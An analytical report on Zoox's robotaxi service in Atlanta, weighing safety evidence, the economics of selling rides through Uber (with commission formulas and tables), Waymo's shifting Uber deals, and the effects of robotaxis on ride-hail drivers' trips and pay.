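In the week Zoox filed the recall, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with the police and other emergency services, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). Three weeks later, NHTSA granted Zoox its commercial exemption. Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, discussed the fire on the day paid rides began, and *Zoox CEO says autonomous vehicles need regulation* (Moriarty, 2026) reported her view that the industry needs rules.

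### The evidence on Waymo

Waymo's record is much easier to judge, and the IIHS study of July 2026 is the best recent independent attempt to do so. The researchers started with the crash reports that Waymo, Zoox, Cruise and other companies sent NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates. They also excluded about a quarter of the reported crashes because the automated system was off, the car was not on a public road, or no real crash had happened. That left 736 crashes.

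They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag had gone off, but not if someone complained of pain but left the scene. This step matters because companies report almost everything, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Of the 159 crashes that remained, 89 involved Waymo and 10 involved Zoox. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo because they had no mileage for the other companies.

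Operating without a driver, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though Waymo had driven much less there.

Chance and missed crashes are unlikely to explain the overall result. With only 64 driverless crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59 to 75 per cent, allowing for chance alone. The advantage would disappear only if the researchers had missed well over a hundred crashes that people would have reported.

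The study compares robotaxis with human drivers in the same city, which only partly corrects for a company's choice of streets and weather. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a robotaxi could beat that average and still be less safe than a careful driver. The data end in 2024, before Waymo opened in Atlanta. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the cars were safer "on a limited scale", but that the current reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

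Waymo itself reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, which is very close to the independent study's figure. It also reports 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. That is a difference of 47 crashes, which implies about 50 for human drivers and three for Waymo.

Waymo's record shows that a robotaxi can be safer than human drivers, but Zoox still has to show that its own is, because it has different software, sensors and brakes, and its own remote staff. Two companies can drive in the same city with very different results. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after a collision. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, while Waymo kept operating. The Cruise car had moved off with an injured person close by, a danger much like the fault Zoox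 found after its e-scooter crash.

A first comparison of Zoox's robotaxis with human drivers could start now, if it covers common crashes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), all from Waymo, published a comparison with human drivers when Waymo had 7.1 million driverless miles. They found 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, or about three in total. Zoox has a little under half that distance.

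### School buses in Atlanta

A robotaxi fleet can have a good average safety record and still repeat a dangerous mistake. In September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off, with its red lights flashing and its stop sign out. Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the lights and sign were out of the car's view. NHTSA opened an investigation that October, and in December Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 vehicles. By then, Austin's school district had reported more such cases, some of them after Waymo had updated its software.

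A car can pass a school bus illegally many times without hitting anyone, so these violations barely show up in crash statistics. They depend on local details such as where buses stop, how streets meet, and when schools finish. Zoox's first weeks in Atlanta fell in the school term, and the company has had test vehicles there since 2025, giving it time to learn how the city's buses operate. It does not appear to have published how its robotaxi performs around school buses.

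### What to ask before public rides begin

Atlanta's own crash record will not settle much by 2027. Ten robotaxis that each drove as much as the average Waymo would need more than a year to cover 750,000 miles. Even then, they could show a lower crash rate than human drivers only if they had no crash serious enough to report to the police. Residents and officials should therefore ask for Zoox's figures from every city, as well as local figures on the smaller problems that come before a crash:

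- **Driverless miles**, for each city and month, with test vehicles counted separately. Waymo (2025) already publishes its miles for each location in files that anyone can download.
- **Crashes in those miles**, each with its federal report number, so that people can match the two sets of records. Zoox should say which ones caused injuries and which ones a driver would normally report to the police.
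- **Zoox's safety target for Atlanta and its current estimate**, in miles per collision, injury and death. A promise to be "significantly safer" is not a figure.
- **Hard braking, requests for remote guidance and blocked traffic lanes**, all per 1,000 miles. If these fall as the robotaxis get to know Atlanta, Zoox is making progress. If they rise each time the operating area grows, it may be expanding too fast.
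- **Encounters with stopped school buses and emergency scenes**, including how many there were, how many the robotaxi handled correctly, and how long it took to move when a firefighter or police officer needed it out of the way.

Georgia gives the city no clear power to demand these figures, but Zoox should already have most of them for its monthly reports to NHTSA. A city official could ask for a copy of the Atlanta pages.

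## Selling rides through Uber as well as Zoox's own app

Even a safe, legal robotaxi can lose money if too few people ride in it. Zoox found all its passengers itself until November 16, 2026, when Uber also began sending it customers in Las Vegas. Zoox has no such arrangement in Atlanta, and Uber's contract with Waymo probably prevents one there until 2028.

### A Zoox ride on Uber

Uber customers in Las Vegas who want a Zoox have to request an ordinary ride, with no guarantee of getting one. According to Technopolis News, five ride types can bring a Zoox: UberX, Comfort, Electric, Comfort Electric and Wait & Save, which is cheaper but slower. Uber may send a Zoox if one is free nearby and the trip fits inside Zoox's operating area. Otherwise the customer gets a human driver, or perhaps a robotaxi from Hyundai-owned Motional.

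As with Waymo in Atlanta, Uber customers can't choose a Zoox, but they can raise their odds of getting one in the app's settings. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors in November that a separate autonomous option would come "as availability and reliability improve". The delay makes sense while fleets are small. If 50 people leaving a concert all asked for a Zoox and five were free, 45 would have to wait or book again, whereas under the present system Uber sends them another car.

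Uber says in its guide to Motional's robotaxis in the city that it notifies riders each time it matches them with one and lets them choose whether to take it. A match with a Zoox presumably works the same way.

Kommersant reported that Uber riders pay no surcharge for a robotaxi. The same trip may therefore be cheaper on Uber than on Zoox's own app, where fares were initially slightly higher than for a standard Uber. If that difference remains, people who book through Zoox will pay slightly more to know which vehicle will come.

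Uber handles booking, dispatch and payment (Singh, 2026, *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber*), while Zoox looks after the vehicles. Uber provides maintenance and other services for some developers but not for Zoox in Las Vegas, so Zoox cleans, charges and repairs the robotaxis at its own depots, and its own staff give remote guidance. The companies have said less about customer support. Passengers would presumably take fare complaints to Uber and problems during the ride to Zoox, whose staff they can reach from the cabin.

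When Zoox and Uber announced the partnership in March 2026, they planned to start in Las Vegas that summer and in Los Angeles by mid-2027. The Las Vegas launch was about two months late. The Los Angeles launch is still due in 2027, though paid rides there depend on California's permission. Zoox will keep its own app running in both cities.

The two companies also have a multi-year agreement to be the rideshare and robotaxi partners of MGM Resorts International, which runs several of the largest hotels on the Strip. They will work with MGM on pick-up points and signs. This is useful because a big casino hotel has several entrances, and a passenger who goes to the wrong one can face a long walk while the robotaxi blocks the kerb.

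Zoox shares the Las Vegas market on Uber with Motional. Motional's cars there had also become fully driverless by 2 December, according to *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Broderick, 2026). Nevada's permit for up to 1,000 robotaxis covers Uber's partnerships with both companies, so Zoox may not be able to run all 1,000.

### Why Uber stopped building its own

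Uber once thought it had to develop its own self-driving car, because a rival that no longer had to pay drivers could charge less and might take its customers. In 2015 Uber set up a research centre in Pittsburgh and hired dozens of people from Carnegie Mellon University's robotics programme.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving test car had killed a pedestrian. Federal investigators found that the system had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The investigators also blamed Uber's weak safety culture and poor supervision of its safety drivers.

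Uber stopped its road tests for most of that year. The unit was still losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and in December 2020 Uber agreed to sell it to Aurora, another self-driving company. Uber invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

Uber now wants to be the place where people book other companies' vehicles. It has more than 30 autonomous partners, but these include makers of delivery robots and drones, and some have no commercial service yet. The number of cities served is a better guide to the scale: according to Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026), customers could get autonomous vehicles in seven cities in August, and the company hoped to reach as many as 15 by the end of the year.

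Uber no longer develops self-driving software, but it expects to commit more than $10 billion over the coming years to vehicle purchases, infrastructure and stakes in developers. That is about equal to its free cash flow over the previous twelve months. The spending includes more than $100 million for charging hubs, according to Insurance Journal. Uber is also sending out hundreds of cars with sensors to record driving data for its partners.

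Uber's partners have promised about 120,000 vehicles, without a firm date. In November Uber announced a target of more than 2,000 autonomous cars by 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). That is less than 2 per cent of the promised total, which is best read as a statement of intent.

### The case for joining a marketplace

Uber's argument starts with the cost of an idle robotaxi. When a human driver waits for a ride, Uber pays for neither the car nor the time. A robotaxi's owner pays for the vehicle, the depot and the remote staff whether or not anyone is aboard. The owner's finances therefore depend heavily on utilisation, the share of a vehicle's available time that it spends carrying paying passengers. This part of the argument is hard to dispute, and Zoox has more reason than most to care about utilisation because it pays for its own factory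 as well as its fleet.

Utilisation is hard to keep high because demand comes in peaks. Suppose a district has 200 ride requests an hour on Friday evening and 40 on Tuesday morning, and each robotaxi can complete two rides an hour. A company would need 100 vehicles to serve everyone on Friday, and 80 of them would sit idle on Tuesday. With only 20 vehicles, it would keep them all busy but turn away 160 people an hour on Friday, and some of them would stop opening its app.

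Uber can solve this problem by giving some of the rides on its platform to those 20 robotaxis and the rest to human drivers. All the customers get a car, and the robotaxis stay busy on both days. A company with only robotaxis can't match this, though it can reduce the problem by charging more at busy times and recharging its vehicles at quiet ones. This seems to be the strongest of Uber's claims, at least as long as enough people drive for Uber.

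Uber also has an existing customer base, with 215 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), a summary of Uber's financial filing. Zoox's waitlist has about 500,000 people. But the worldwide figure exaggerates the advantage, because it includes people who only order food and people in cities where Zoox will never drive. The benefit to Zoox depends on how many people near one of its vehicles would ride in it through Uber but would not have used Zoox's app. In Las Vegas that could be many, since someone visiting for three nights may well have Uber on their phone and see no reason to install another app.

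If these claims are right, a developer should get more rides per vehicle by joining Uber. Invezz's *Amazon Zoox taps Uber platform to accelerate robotaxi rollout* (2026) reported Uber's claim that robotaxis on its platform make about 30 per cent more trips a day. Longport's *UBER (Trans)*, a broker's summary of a call with investors, gives a figure of around 30 trips per car per day.

Waymo provides a rough check. It makes about 500,000 trips a week with some 3,000 vehicles, or about 24 a day each, and gets most of those bookings through its own app. Thirty a day is 25 per cent more, so Uber's claim is believable. Other developers wouldn't necessarily gain as much, because Uber has had only small robotaxi fleets to share among many customers, and almost any vehicle would be busy under those conditions. A fleet of thousands might get fewer rides per vehicle on the same platform. Waymo's figure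 also shows that a developer with a popular app can get most of those 30 daily trips without Uber.

### How much commission is too much

More rides help Zoox only if Uber takes a small enough share of the fare. The companies did not disclose how they divide the money, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Strikes Deal With Amazon’s Zoox to Offer Robotaxi Rides* (2026), so the numbers in this example are invented.

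A robotaxi costs $200 a day to own and support, however much it drives. Each ride brings in $15 and costs $3 in electricity, cleaning and wear, which leaves $12. Zoox's own app supplies 15 rides a day, which contribute $180, so the robotaxi loses $20 a day. If a ride takes 15 minutes and the robotaxi is available for 16 hours a day, its utilisation is 23 per cent.

Zoox then joins Uber, which takes a commission of 25 per cent and supplies eight extra rides a day. Zoox keeps $8.25 from each ride after commission and running costs, or $66 a day. This turns its daily loss of $20 into a profit of $46 and raises utilisation to 36 per cent. With these figures, Zoox would gain from any commission below 80 per cent, because each extra ride would bring in more than the $3 it costs to run.

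That result overstates the benefit of Uber because it assumes that nobody switches from Zoox's app to Uber's. Suppose five of the 15 do, perhaps because they already have Uber open. Zoox then pays commission on 13 rides, although only eight are new. At 25 per cent, the commission is $48.75, while the new rides contribute $96. Zoox still gains, but its daily profit falls to about $27.

The commission at which joining stops paying is

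c = [e ÷ (e + s)] × [(p − v) ÷ p]

where e is the number of extra rides, s the number that switched from Zoox's app, p the fare and v the running cost of a ride. With eight extra rides and five switched ones, c is 49 per cent. The fixed cost of $200 does not appear in the formula, because Zoox pays it either way. It does decide whether the robotaxi makes a profit, and for that the commission has to be below 39 per cent. Between 39 and 49 per cent, joining Uber would reduce Zoox's losses without ending them.

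The result depends heavily on how many of Uber's rides are really new:

| Extra rides a day | Rides that switched from Zoox's app | Commission at which joining stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 49% |
| 5 | 8 | 31% |
| 3 | 10 | 18% |

A lower fare on Uber makes the deal worse. If the Uber fare in the second row were $13 while Zoox's app still charged $15, the limit would fall from 49 to 41 per cent.

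Uber's commission could be far from 25 per cent. Its revenue in the third quarter was about a quarter of what its customers spent, but that average includes food delivery and freight. A developer with a vehicle Uber badly wants could also negotiate a lower rate. The companies may instead use a different kind of deal, such as a fixed payment for each trip.

Zoox's fleet of roughly 100 vehicles probably limits how much it can gain from the partnership for now. If its vehicles are already busy on Friday evening, an Uber booking at that time replaces a ride through Zoox's own app, on which it would have paid no commission. The partnership should become more valuable if the factory delivers a much larger fleet, because Zoox will then have many more quiet hours to fill.

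### Who needs whom

The bottom row of the table shows why a successful developer might leave Uber. As more people get used to the developer's own app, a growing share of its Uber bookings come from customers who could have booked with it directly, some of whom may have first discovered it through Uber. Zoox is in a good position to win over such customers because passengers can easily see that its vehicle is unusual, and the cabin is full of Zoox's own touchscreens.

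Uber replies that developers can do both. It expects some to run their own apps while also using Uber to reach more people and fill their vehicles, as hotels take bookings on their own websites and through travel sites. The comparison is reasonable, since hotels will pay a commission to fill empty rooms, though they have little reason to if they are full every night. Zoox sells rides both ways in Las Vegas, where Uber accepts that its partner is also its competitor.

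Amazon, which owns Zoox, could also advertise robotaxi rides to Prime subscribers or give them a discount, much as it does with groceries. It does not appear to have announced such a plan. A Prime discount would not solve the problem of peak demand, because Amazon has no human drivers to carry the passengers Zoox can't. Amazon's money may matter more than its customers, because Zoox can afford to run half-empty vehicles for years if Amazon is willing to pay, while a small developer might have to accept Uber's terms to survive.

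Uber would face a harder problem if one developer had most of the robotaxis in a city. Customers who wanted a robotaxi would use whichever app offered that company's vehicles, and Uber would have to accept the company's terms or go without them. Khosrowshahi wrote in August that a few years ago many people expected one AI model to win, but there are now several good ones with different strengths. He expects robotaxis to develop similarly, with different developers doing best in different places and Uber connecting them all to passengers.

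Changing robotaxi suppliers is much harder than the analogy suggests. A business can switch from one AI model to another in an afternoon, while a new robotaxi company needs vehicles, depots, a map of the city and sometimes a permit. Uber itself noted that robotaxis are physical, regulated machines that companies have to introduce city by city, and concluded that this makes its help even more valuable. The same difficulty also protects a developer that arrives first. Waymo has about thirty times as many vehicles as Zoox, so for now the American market looks more like the one Uber's critics worry about.

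Uber's best numerical evidence is its market share. It said in August that its share was higher than a year earlier in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix, where robotaxis are well established, even in the areas where they operate. That counts against robotaxis already taking over. But Uber did not define the market it was measuring. The same document also names Los Angeles and San Francisco among the cities where Uber's prices had fallen most, so cheaper rides could explain much of the gain.

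Transport Topics noted that some investors doubt Uber's future despite its many partnerships, most of which will take years to produce results. PYMNTS's *Uber Looks to AI and Autonomous Vehicles to Drive Next-Gen Growth* quotes Khosrowshahi as saying that autonomous vehicles "will not be profitable for a few years", and adds that Uber has launched other unprofitable services that later made money.

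Zoox also has reason to be cautious because Uber has invested in Zoox's competitors and promised to buy vehicles, whose cost it needs to recover. Washenko (2026), in *Uber is no longer offering Waymo rides in Phoenix*, suggested that Uber might start relying on its own robotaxis instead of outside partners. If a Zoox and a car that Uber helped pay for were equally close to a customer, Uber would have a financial reason to send its own. Zoox could ask for a contract that forbids this, but might struggle to prove a violation because Uber runs the dispatch software.

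### Waymo tries both arrangements

In Phoenix, Waymo took bookings through both its own app and Uber, as Zoox now does in Las Vegas. In Atlanta and Austin, people can book Waymo only through Uber. Uber's *Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) described the June 2025 Atlanta launch as exclusive.

The Phoenix pilot ended after three years. Popa (2026), in *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix*, reported its end on 29 June 2026, though another account dates it to May. Phoenix is the closer parallel to Zoox's position in Las Vegas, and it is not encouraging for Uber. Waymo could compare bookings through Uber with bookings through its own app in the same city, and decided it could manage without Uber's. Neither company has published what it earned there, so the reason may have been money, a wish to control the service, or simply that both had finished with the experiment.

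A month later, Waymo told Uber that it would launch its own app in Atlanta and Austin in January 2028. Uber's shares fell more than 4 per cent, according to *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (Popa, 2026). Waymo will still be on Uber in both cities after its own app launches, though some headlines suggested otherwise, such as Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi role as app control battle intensifies* (Huang, 2026) reports that the contract itself is expected to end in May 2028. Technopolis News says the deal ends in January, but only the exclusivity seems to end then.

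Anyone in Atlanta who wants a Waymo therefore still has to use Uber. EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026) confirmed this in November and reported that Uber will list Waymo as long as the companies' agreement lasts. They could extend it beyond May 2028, but neither has announced an extension.

Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, gave one reason for the change when she called booking through Uber a "crapshoot", because customers can't be sure of getting a Waymo. Uber's system matches customers with cars, as intended, but Waymo has spent years persuading people to prefer its vehicles, and many of those people get a human driver when they ask for a ride. Zoox has the same problem in Las Vegas, and perhaps a worse one, because it designed a whole vehicle that passengers would prefer and Uber's customers can't specifically request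 it.

Waymo and Uber also quarrelled about the service. IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Financial Times, describes Waymo's complaints about route planning and the cleanliness of its cars, and Uber's complaints about limits on how it could deploy them. When a group of Waymos got lost in Atlanta in May 2026, people familiar with the matter blamed Uber's routing. Uber had meanwhile written to Waymo about cars that illegally passed school buses. These accounts are anonymous, so it is hard to say who was right, but they show that disputes can arise when one company runs the software and another looks after the fleet. Zoox has avoided much of this in Las Vegas by doing its own maintenance.

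Uber and Waymo have also lobbied for different rules, and neither set would suit Zoox. In New Jersey, Uber proposed that human drivers should provide at least 85 per cent of a robotaxi platform's trips during a three-year pilot. An app that offers only robotaxis could not meet this requirement, so its owner would probably have to sell rides through a platform that also has human drivers, such as Uber. Waymo favoured high licence fees for new operators of autonomous vehicles, which would be easier for a company with 3,000 vehicles to pay than for one with 100.

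Waymo opened quickly in Atlanta without having to build up a local customer base, which is good evidence that Uber helps a developer enter a city. But Waymo plans to add its own app there on the earliest date its contract allows, so there is much weaker evidence that a large developer will want to stay with Uber.

Uber told investors in August that Waymo was still an important partner and that adding other developers would make Uber less dependent on any one company, according to Statementdog's *優步 (UBER) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Uber plans to have autonomous vehicles in 28 cities by 2028. Adding developers is a sensible response to losing exclusivity, but it depends on them providing enough vehicles and a service as good as Waymo's.

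### What this means for Zoox in Atlanta

An Uber spokesperson said the end of exclusivity would free the company to add other autonomous vehicle providers in Atlanta and Austin, which implies that Uber can't add them now. If so, Zoox could not offer rides through Uber in Atlanta before January 2028 unless Waymo agreed to an exception. The restriction would also explain why Uber and Zoox's partnership covers Las Vegas and Los Angeles but not Austin, where Zoox's robotaxi has been on the road since March.

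The restriction should do Zoox little harm in 2027, when it expects to have only Explorers in Atlanta. Uber's main offer is a large number of paying customers, but Zoox can't yet charge riders or carry many of them. Zoox may benefit from building up its own app first, because it will know how many riders it can attract alone before it negotiates a commission.

The timing could then suit Zoox. It will probably open paid rides to anyone in Atlanta between early 2028 and early 2029, just as Uber becomes free to list them. By then, Uber will be about to share its Waymo customers with Waymo's own app, and it could lose Waymo's cars altogether in May. Uber would welcome a second robotaxi company that already had a map, a depot and permission to operate in the city. Zoox could reasonably ask for a lower commission than it would get today, or for a button that lets customers choose its vehicle.

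Zoox would not be Uber's only option. Uber plans to bring in several other developers by 2028, and any of them could choose Atlanta. Zoox could also turn to Lyft, which already works with May Mobility in the city and might want another partner. Zoox's bargaining power will depend mostly on the size of its fleet. It would be a novelty on Uber's app with 20 vehicles in Atlanta, but could replace a good part of what Waymo might take away if it had several hundred.

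Zoox will also face a stronger competitor from January 2028, when Waymo's own app will let people in Atlanta book a Waymo specifically for the first time. By then Waymo will have a much larger fleet than Zoox and well over two years of paid service in the city. If Zoox still has a waitlist, many of the people who most want a driverless ride will have settled on Waymo.

Las Vegas should give early signs of whether Zoox will want to sell rides through Uber in Atlanta. Discounts on Zoox's own app would suggest that it is trying to keep its customers off Uber. If Zoox instead sends more vehicles to Las Vegas and Uber adds the separate autonomous option, both companies probably think the partnership is working. The clearest measure would be the share of Zoox's Uber passengers who had never used Zoox's app, which only the two companies can calculate.

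## What robotaxis change for drivers and other workers

Uber relies on having enough willing drivers to meet demand on busy days. Some of its drivers in Atlanta say robotaxis are already costing them money. They now compete with Waymo, and Zoox will add to that competition once it opens its service to the public.

### How many drivers one robotaxi could replace

Nobody seems to publish a current count of Atlanta's taxi and ride-hailing drivers. Brookings (2017) put the number in the metropolitan area at 13,249, apparently counting self-employed people who carry passengers. NBER's *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment* reports that the national number grew from about 800,000 in 2016 to more than 1.2 million in 2019. If Atlanta's number grew at the same rate, the area had about 20,000 drivers before the pandemic, and it could well have more today. The District of Columbia, which has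 far fewer people than metropolitan Atlanta, has about 35,000 gig workers according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), though that presumably includes people who deliver food.

Waymo had about 100 robotaxis in Atlanta in February 2026, and Zoox probably has fewer than 20. But a robotaxi operates for much longer each day than a driver works. Waymo's vehicles average about 24 rides a day, or 167 a week. If each is available for 16 hours a day, that is 1.5 rides an hour. The table is based on the assumptions that drivers also complete 1.5 rides an hour and that every robotaxi passenger would otherwise have ridden with a driver.

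| Hours a driver works each week | Rides the driver gives | Drivers whose rides one robotaxi could replace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 11 |
| 20 | 30 | 5.6 |
| 28 | 42 | 4 |
| 40 | 60 | 2.8 |

Most drivers are near the top of the table. Uber's *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026), a policy paper, says that 61 per cent of its drivers and couriers worldwide use the app for less than 20 hours a week. Uber's estimate from California is that one robotaxi does the work of about four drivers.

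If each robotaxi does the work of four drivers, 100 Waymos could replace 400 drivers, or 2 per cent of 20,000. Zoox's federal exemption allows up to 5,000 vehicles over two years, which could in theory replace all 20,000 drivers, but that won't happen in Atlanta by 2028 because the limit covers every city and Zoox has yet to show that it can build so many. A sixth of the 5,000 would replace about 3,300 drivers, a more useful figure for the end of the decade. If half of robotaxi rides were trips that people would not otherwise have taken by car, all these estimates of drivers replaced would halve.

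### What has happened to trips and pay

The best data come from Gridwise, whose app drivers use to track their work across several platforms. Its records cover real trips and earnings, but only for drivers who installed the app, who may drive more than most.

The Rideshare Guy, a publication for drivers, reported Gridwise's first comparison of cities with and without robotaxis, which covered the year to July 2025. Gridwise (2026) then compared five cities, including Atlanta, with the whole country up to the end of 2025. Its newest comparison, *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, covers the same five cities and runs to the second quarter of 2026.

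| What Gridwise measured | Period | Cities with robotaxis | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | Year to July 2025 | Down 3.8 to 6.9% in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Phoenix | Up 1.0% |
| Trips per hour | Year to late 2025 | Down 5.3% | Down 2.6% |
| Hourly pay before costs | Year to late 2025 | Down in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco | Up about 2% |
| Platform's share of the fare | Two years to mid-2026 | Down 17.6% | Up 6.9% |
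| Bonuses per trip | Two years to mid-2026 | Up 186% | Up 41% |

The three cities where hourly pay fell in 2025 are also the ones where robotaxis have taken a large share of the market. The research firm YipitData put that share at 15 per cent of booking value in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 per cent in Phoenix, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*. Trips per hour fell most in Los Angeles, by nearly 10 per cent. Drivers there have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to later Gridwise data reported by Tidmarsh (2026) in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*.

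In San Francisco, the typical fare stayed at $16.95 over the two years to mid-2026, but Uber and Lyft took 47 per cent less of it in fees, and drivers earned 16 per cent more per quarter on average. They may have earned more per hour or worked longer. The average would also have risen, without anyone earning more, if the people who drove least were the first to quit.

Drivers' hourly pay fell in some cities in 2025, but not in Atlanta. The platforms' share of fares there dropped from 18.4 to 13.1 per cent over the two years to mid-2026, a difference of about $1 on a $20 ride.

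### How much of this is due to robotaxis

Trips per hour fell nationwide in 2025, so robotaxis can't explain all of the decline in the five cities. The decline there was about 2.8 percentage points larger than the national one, or a little more than one ride a week for a driver who gives 45. That difference is an estimate of the robotaxis' effect only if the five cities would otherwise have followed the national trend, and Gridwise says it cannot separate robotaxis from other changes in the market.

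Some long-standing drivers in Austin reported losing 30 to 40 per cent of their earnings after Waymo arrived. But Waymo had only about 100 vehicles in the city in June 2025, according to *Uber and Waymo are rolling out robotaxi services in Atlanta* (Liedtka, 2025). Those vehicles are enough to replace the rides of some 400 drivers and could hurt people who worked the same few streets, but they seem too few to cut earnings by a third across the whole city.

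The fall in the platforms' share of fares doesn't match the number of robotaxis in each city either. Los Angeles had more than 600 Waymos by October 2025, according to KQED's *Waymo Continues To Increase Its Footprint In Los Angeles* (2025), yet the platforms' share fell by only 3 per cent there. It fell by 29 per cent in Atlanta, which had far fewer robotaxis, so something else must have affected the share in at least one of those cities.

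Local pay rules can also affect drivers' earnings, independently of robotaxis. In Seattle, a minimum pay law doubled delivery workers' base pay per task, but tips and available tasks fell and monthly earnings did not rise, according to NBER's *Impact of Minimum Pay Rules on Gig Delivery Drivers*.

A fall in the number of drivers is the easiest effect to overlook, because hourly pay can recover as drivers leave. Suppose passengers in a city take 1,500 rides an hour, shared among 1,000 drivers who give 1.5 rides each. Demand then grows by 10 per cent, to 1,650 rides, and robotaxis take 15 per cent of them. That leaves about 1,400 rides for drivers, or 1.4 each. If 65 drivers quit, the remaining 935 are back to 1.5 rides an hour. Without robotaxis, the same growth in demand would have supported 1,100 drivers at that rate.

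Something like this may be happening in Atlanta. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in June that the company was recruiting fewer drivers in Atlanta and Austin, partly to protect existing drivers' earnings, Axios reported. Steady hourly pay in Atlanta is therefore weak evidence that nobody has lost work to robotaxis. Some of the people affected may never have become drivers, so surveys of drivers' pay will miss them.

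### Uber's management

Uber acknowledges in its policy paper that robotaxis "could also mean less work for many drivers over the long run". Khosrowshahi, its chief executive, thinks robots could provide most rides within 20 years, according to Angelo (2026), in *Uber CEO predicts most rides could be robot operated within 20 years*. S&P Global's forecast, cited by Gridwise, is slightly earlier, with robotaxis overtaking human drivers in America in about 2041.

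Uber says drivers' hourly earnings fell in 2025 in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where robotaxis compete with drivers through separate apps, but stayed "consistent" in Atlanta, Austin and Phoenix, where robotaxis and drivers have shared Uber's app. It concludes that drivers do better when robotaxis and human drivers share a platform, which it calls a hybrid network.

Gridwise's figures support Uber's claims about San Francisco and Los Angeles and do not contradict its claim about Atlanta, but they do contradict its claim about Phoenix, where hourly pay fell. A more basic problem with the comparison is that Atlanta and Austin had far fewer robotaxis than the two Californian cities, so drivers in Atlanta and Austin may have done better simply because they had less competition.

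Khosrowshahi told investors in November 2025 that business in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta was growing more than twice as fast as in the rest of the country. He said it was "too soon to tell" whether robotaxis were the cause, according to Uber's published transcript. His caution was justified, because if 100 vehicles are too few to explain a collapse in Austin drivers' pay, they are also too few to explain such fast growth. By early 2026 Uber's executives were less cautious and suggested that robotaxis in Austin and Atlanta were adding to demand rather than taking drivers' trips, as PYMNTS's *Uber Debuts New Services for Autonomous Vehicle Partners* reported.

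Uber also has a commercial interest in the argument, since a law requiring human drivers on every robotaxi platform would push rivals towards its app. Greg Rogers of The Innovation Majority, a think tank, called this an attempt at "regulatory capture" in The Next Web's *Uber lost the self-driving race. Now it wants to write the rules*. That is a good reason to check Uber's numbers, but the estimate of four drivers per robotaxi holds up reasonably well.

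### Drivers and unions

The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union says its members have had lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since Waymo launched in June 2025. Drivers rallied in July 2026 and circulated a petition for regulation, according to 95.5 WSB's *Rideshare drivers rally against Waymo expansion in metro Atlanta* (2026).

The union's evidence is anecdotes and screenshots of earnings that members share in a WhatsApp group. Its representative, Liza Ramsey, acknowledged that it has no combined data and that higher petrol, insurance and maintenance costs could be part of the cause. These costs may explain why the union's account differs from that of Gridwise, which measures pay before expenses. Higher insurance costs would leave a driver with steady hourly pay worse off whether or not Waymo was operating.

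The union wants the proposed fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to pay for training and grants for displaced drivers. One robotaxi gives about 8,700 rides a year, so the fee would raise $4,300 to $8,700 per vehicle annually, or roughly $1,100 to $2,200 for each of the four drivers whose rides it might replace. That could pay for a short course, but it would not replace the income from even a part-time driving job. Waymo has offered to create a $20 million support fund, which is a one-time amount of about $1,700 for each of the 12,000 drivers whose rides its 3,000 vehicles might replace.

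Unions have more influence in Washington, where the city council is considering a bill to allow robotaxis. According to Axios' *Waymo says it'll hire hundreds in D.C. if robotaxis are approved* (2026), Teamsters, transit workers and service workers organised against the bill and recruited Uber and Lyft drivers to testify. The bill includes a tax of 15 cents a mile, partly to help drivers who lose work. The operator would owe 75 cents on a five-mile ride, close to what the Atlanta union wants, but a tax on miles also discourages companies from letting empty vehicles cruise.

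### Who gets the ride

Uber has not published the rule it uses to choose between a driver and a robotaxi when both could take a trip, so outsiders have to infer it from what the platform earns.

On a hypothetical $15 fare, Uber would keep $4 if it paid a driver $11. If it sent its own robotaxi and the ride cost $3 to run, it would keep $12, because it has already paid for the vehicle. If it sent a Zoox and took a 25 per cent commission, it would keep $3.75. Uber would therefore have a strong reason to favour its own robotaxis over drivers, but almost no reason to favour a Zoox over them. The real contracts could change this, for example by guaranteeing a robotaxi developer a minimum number of rides.

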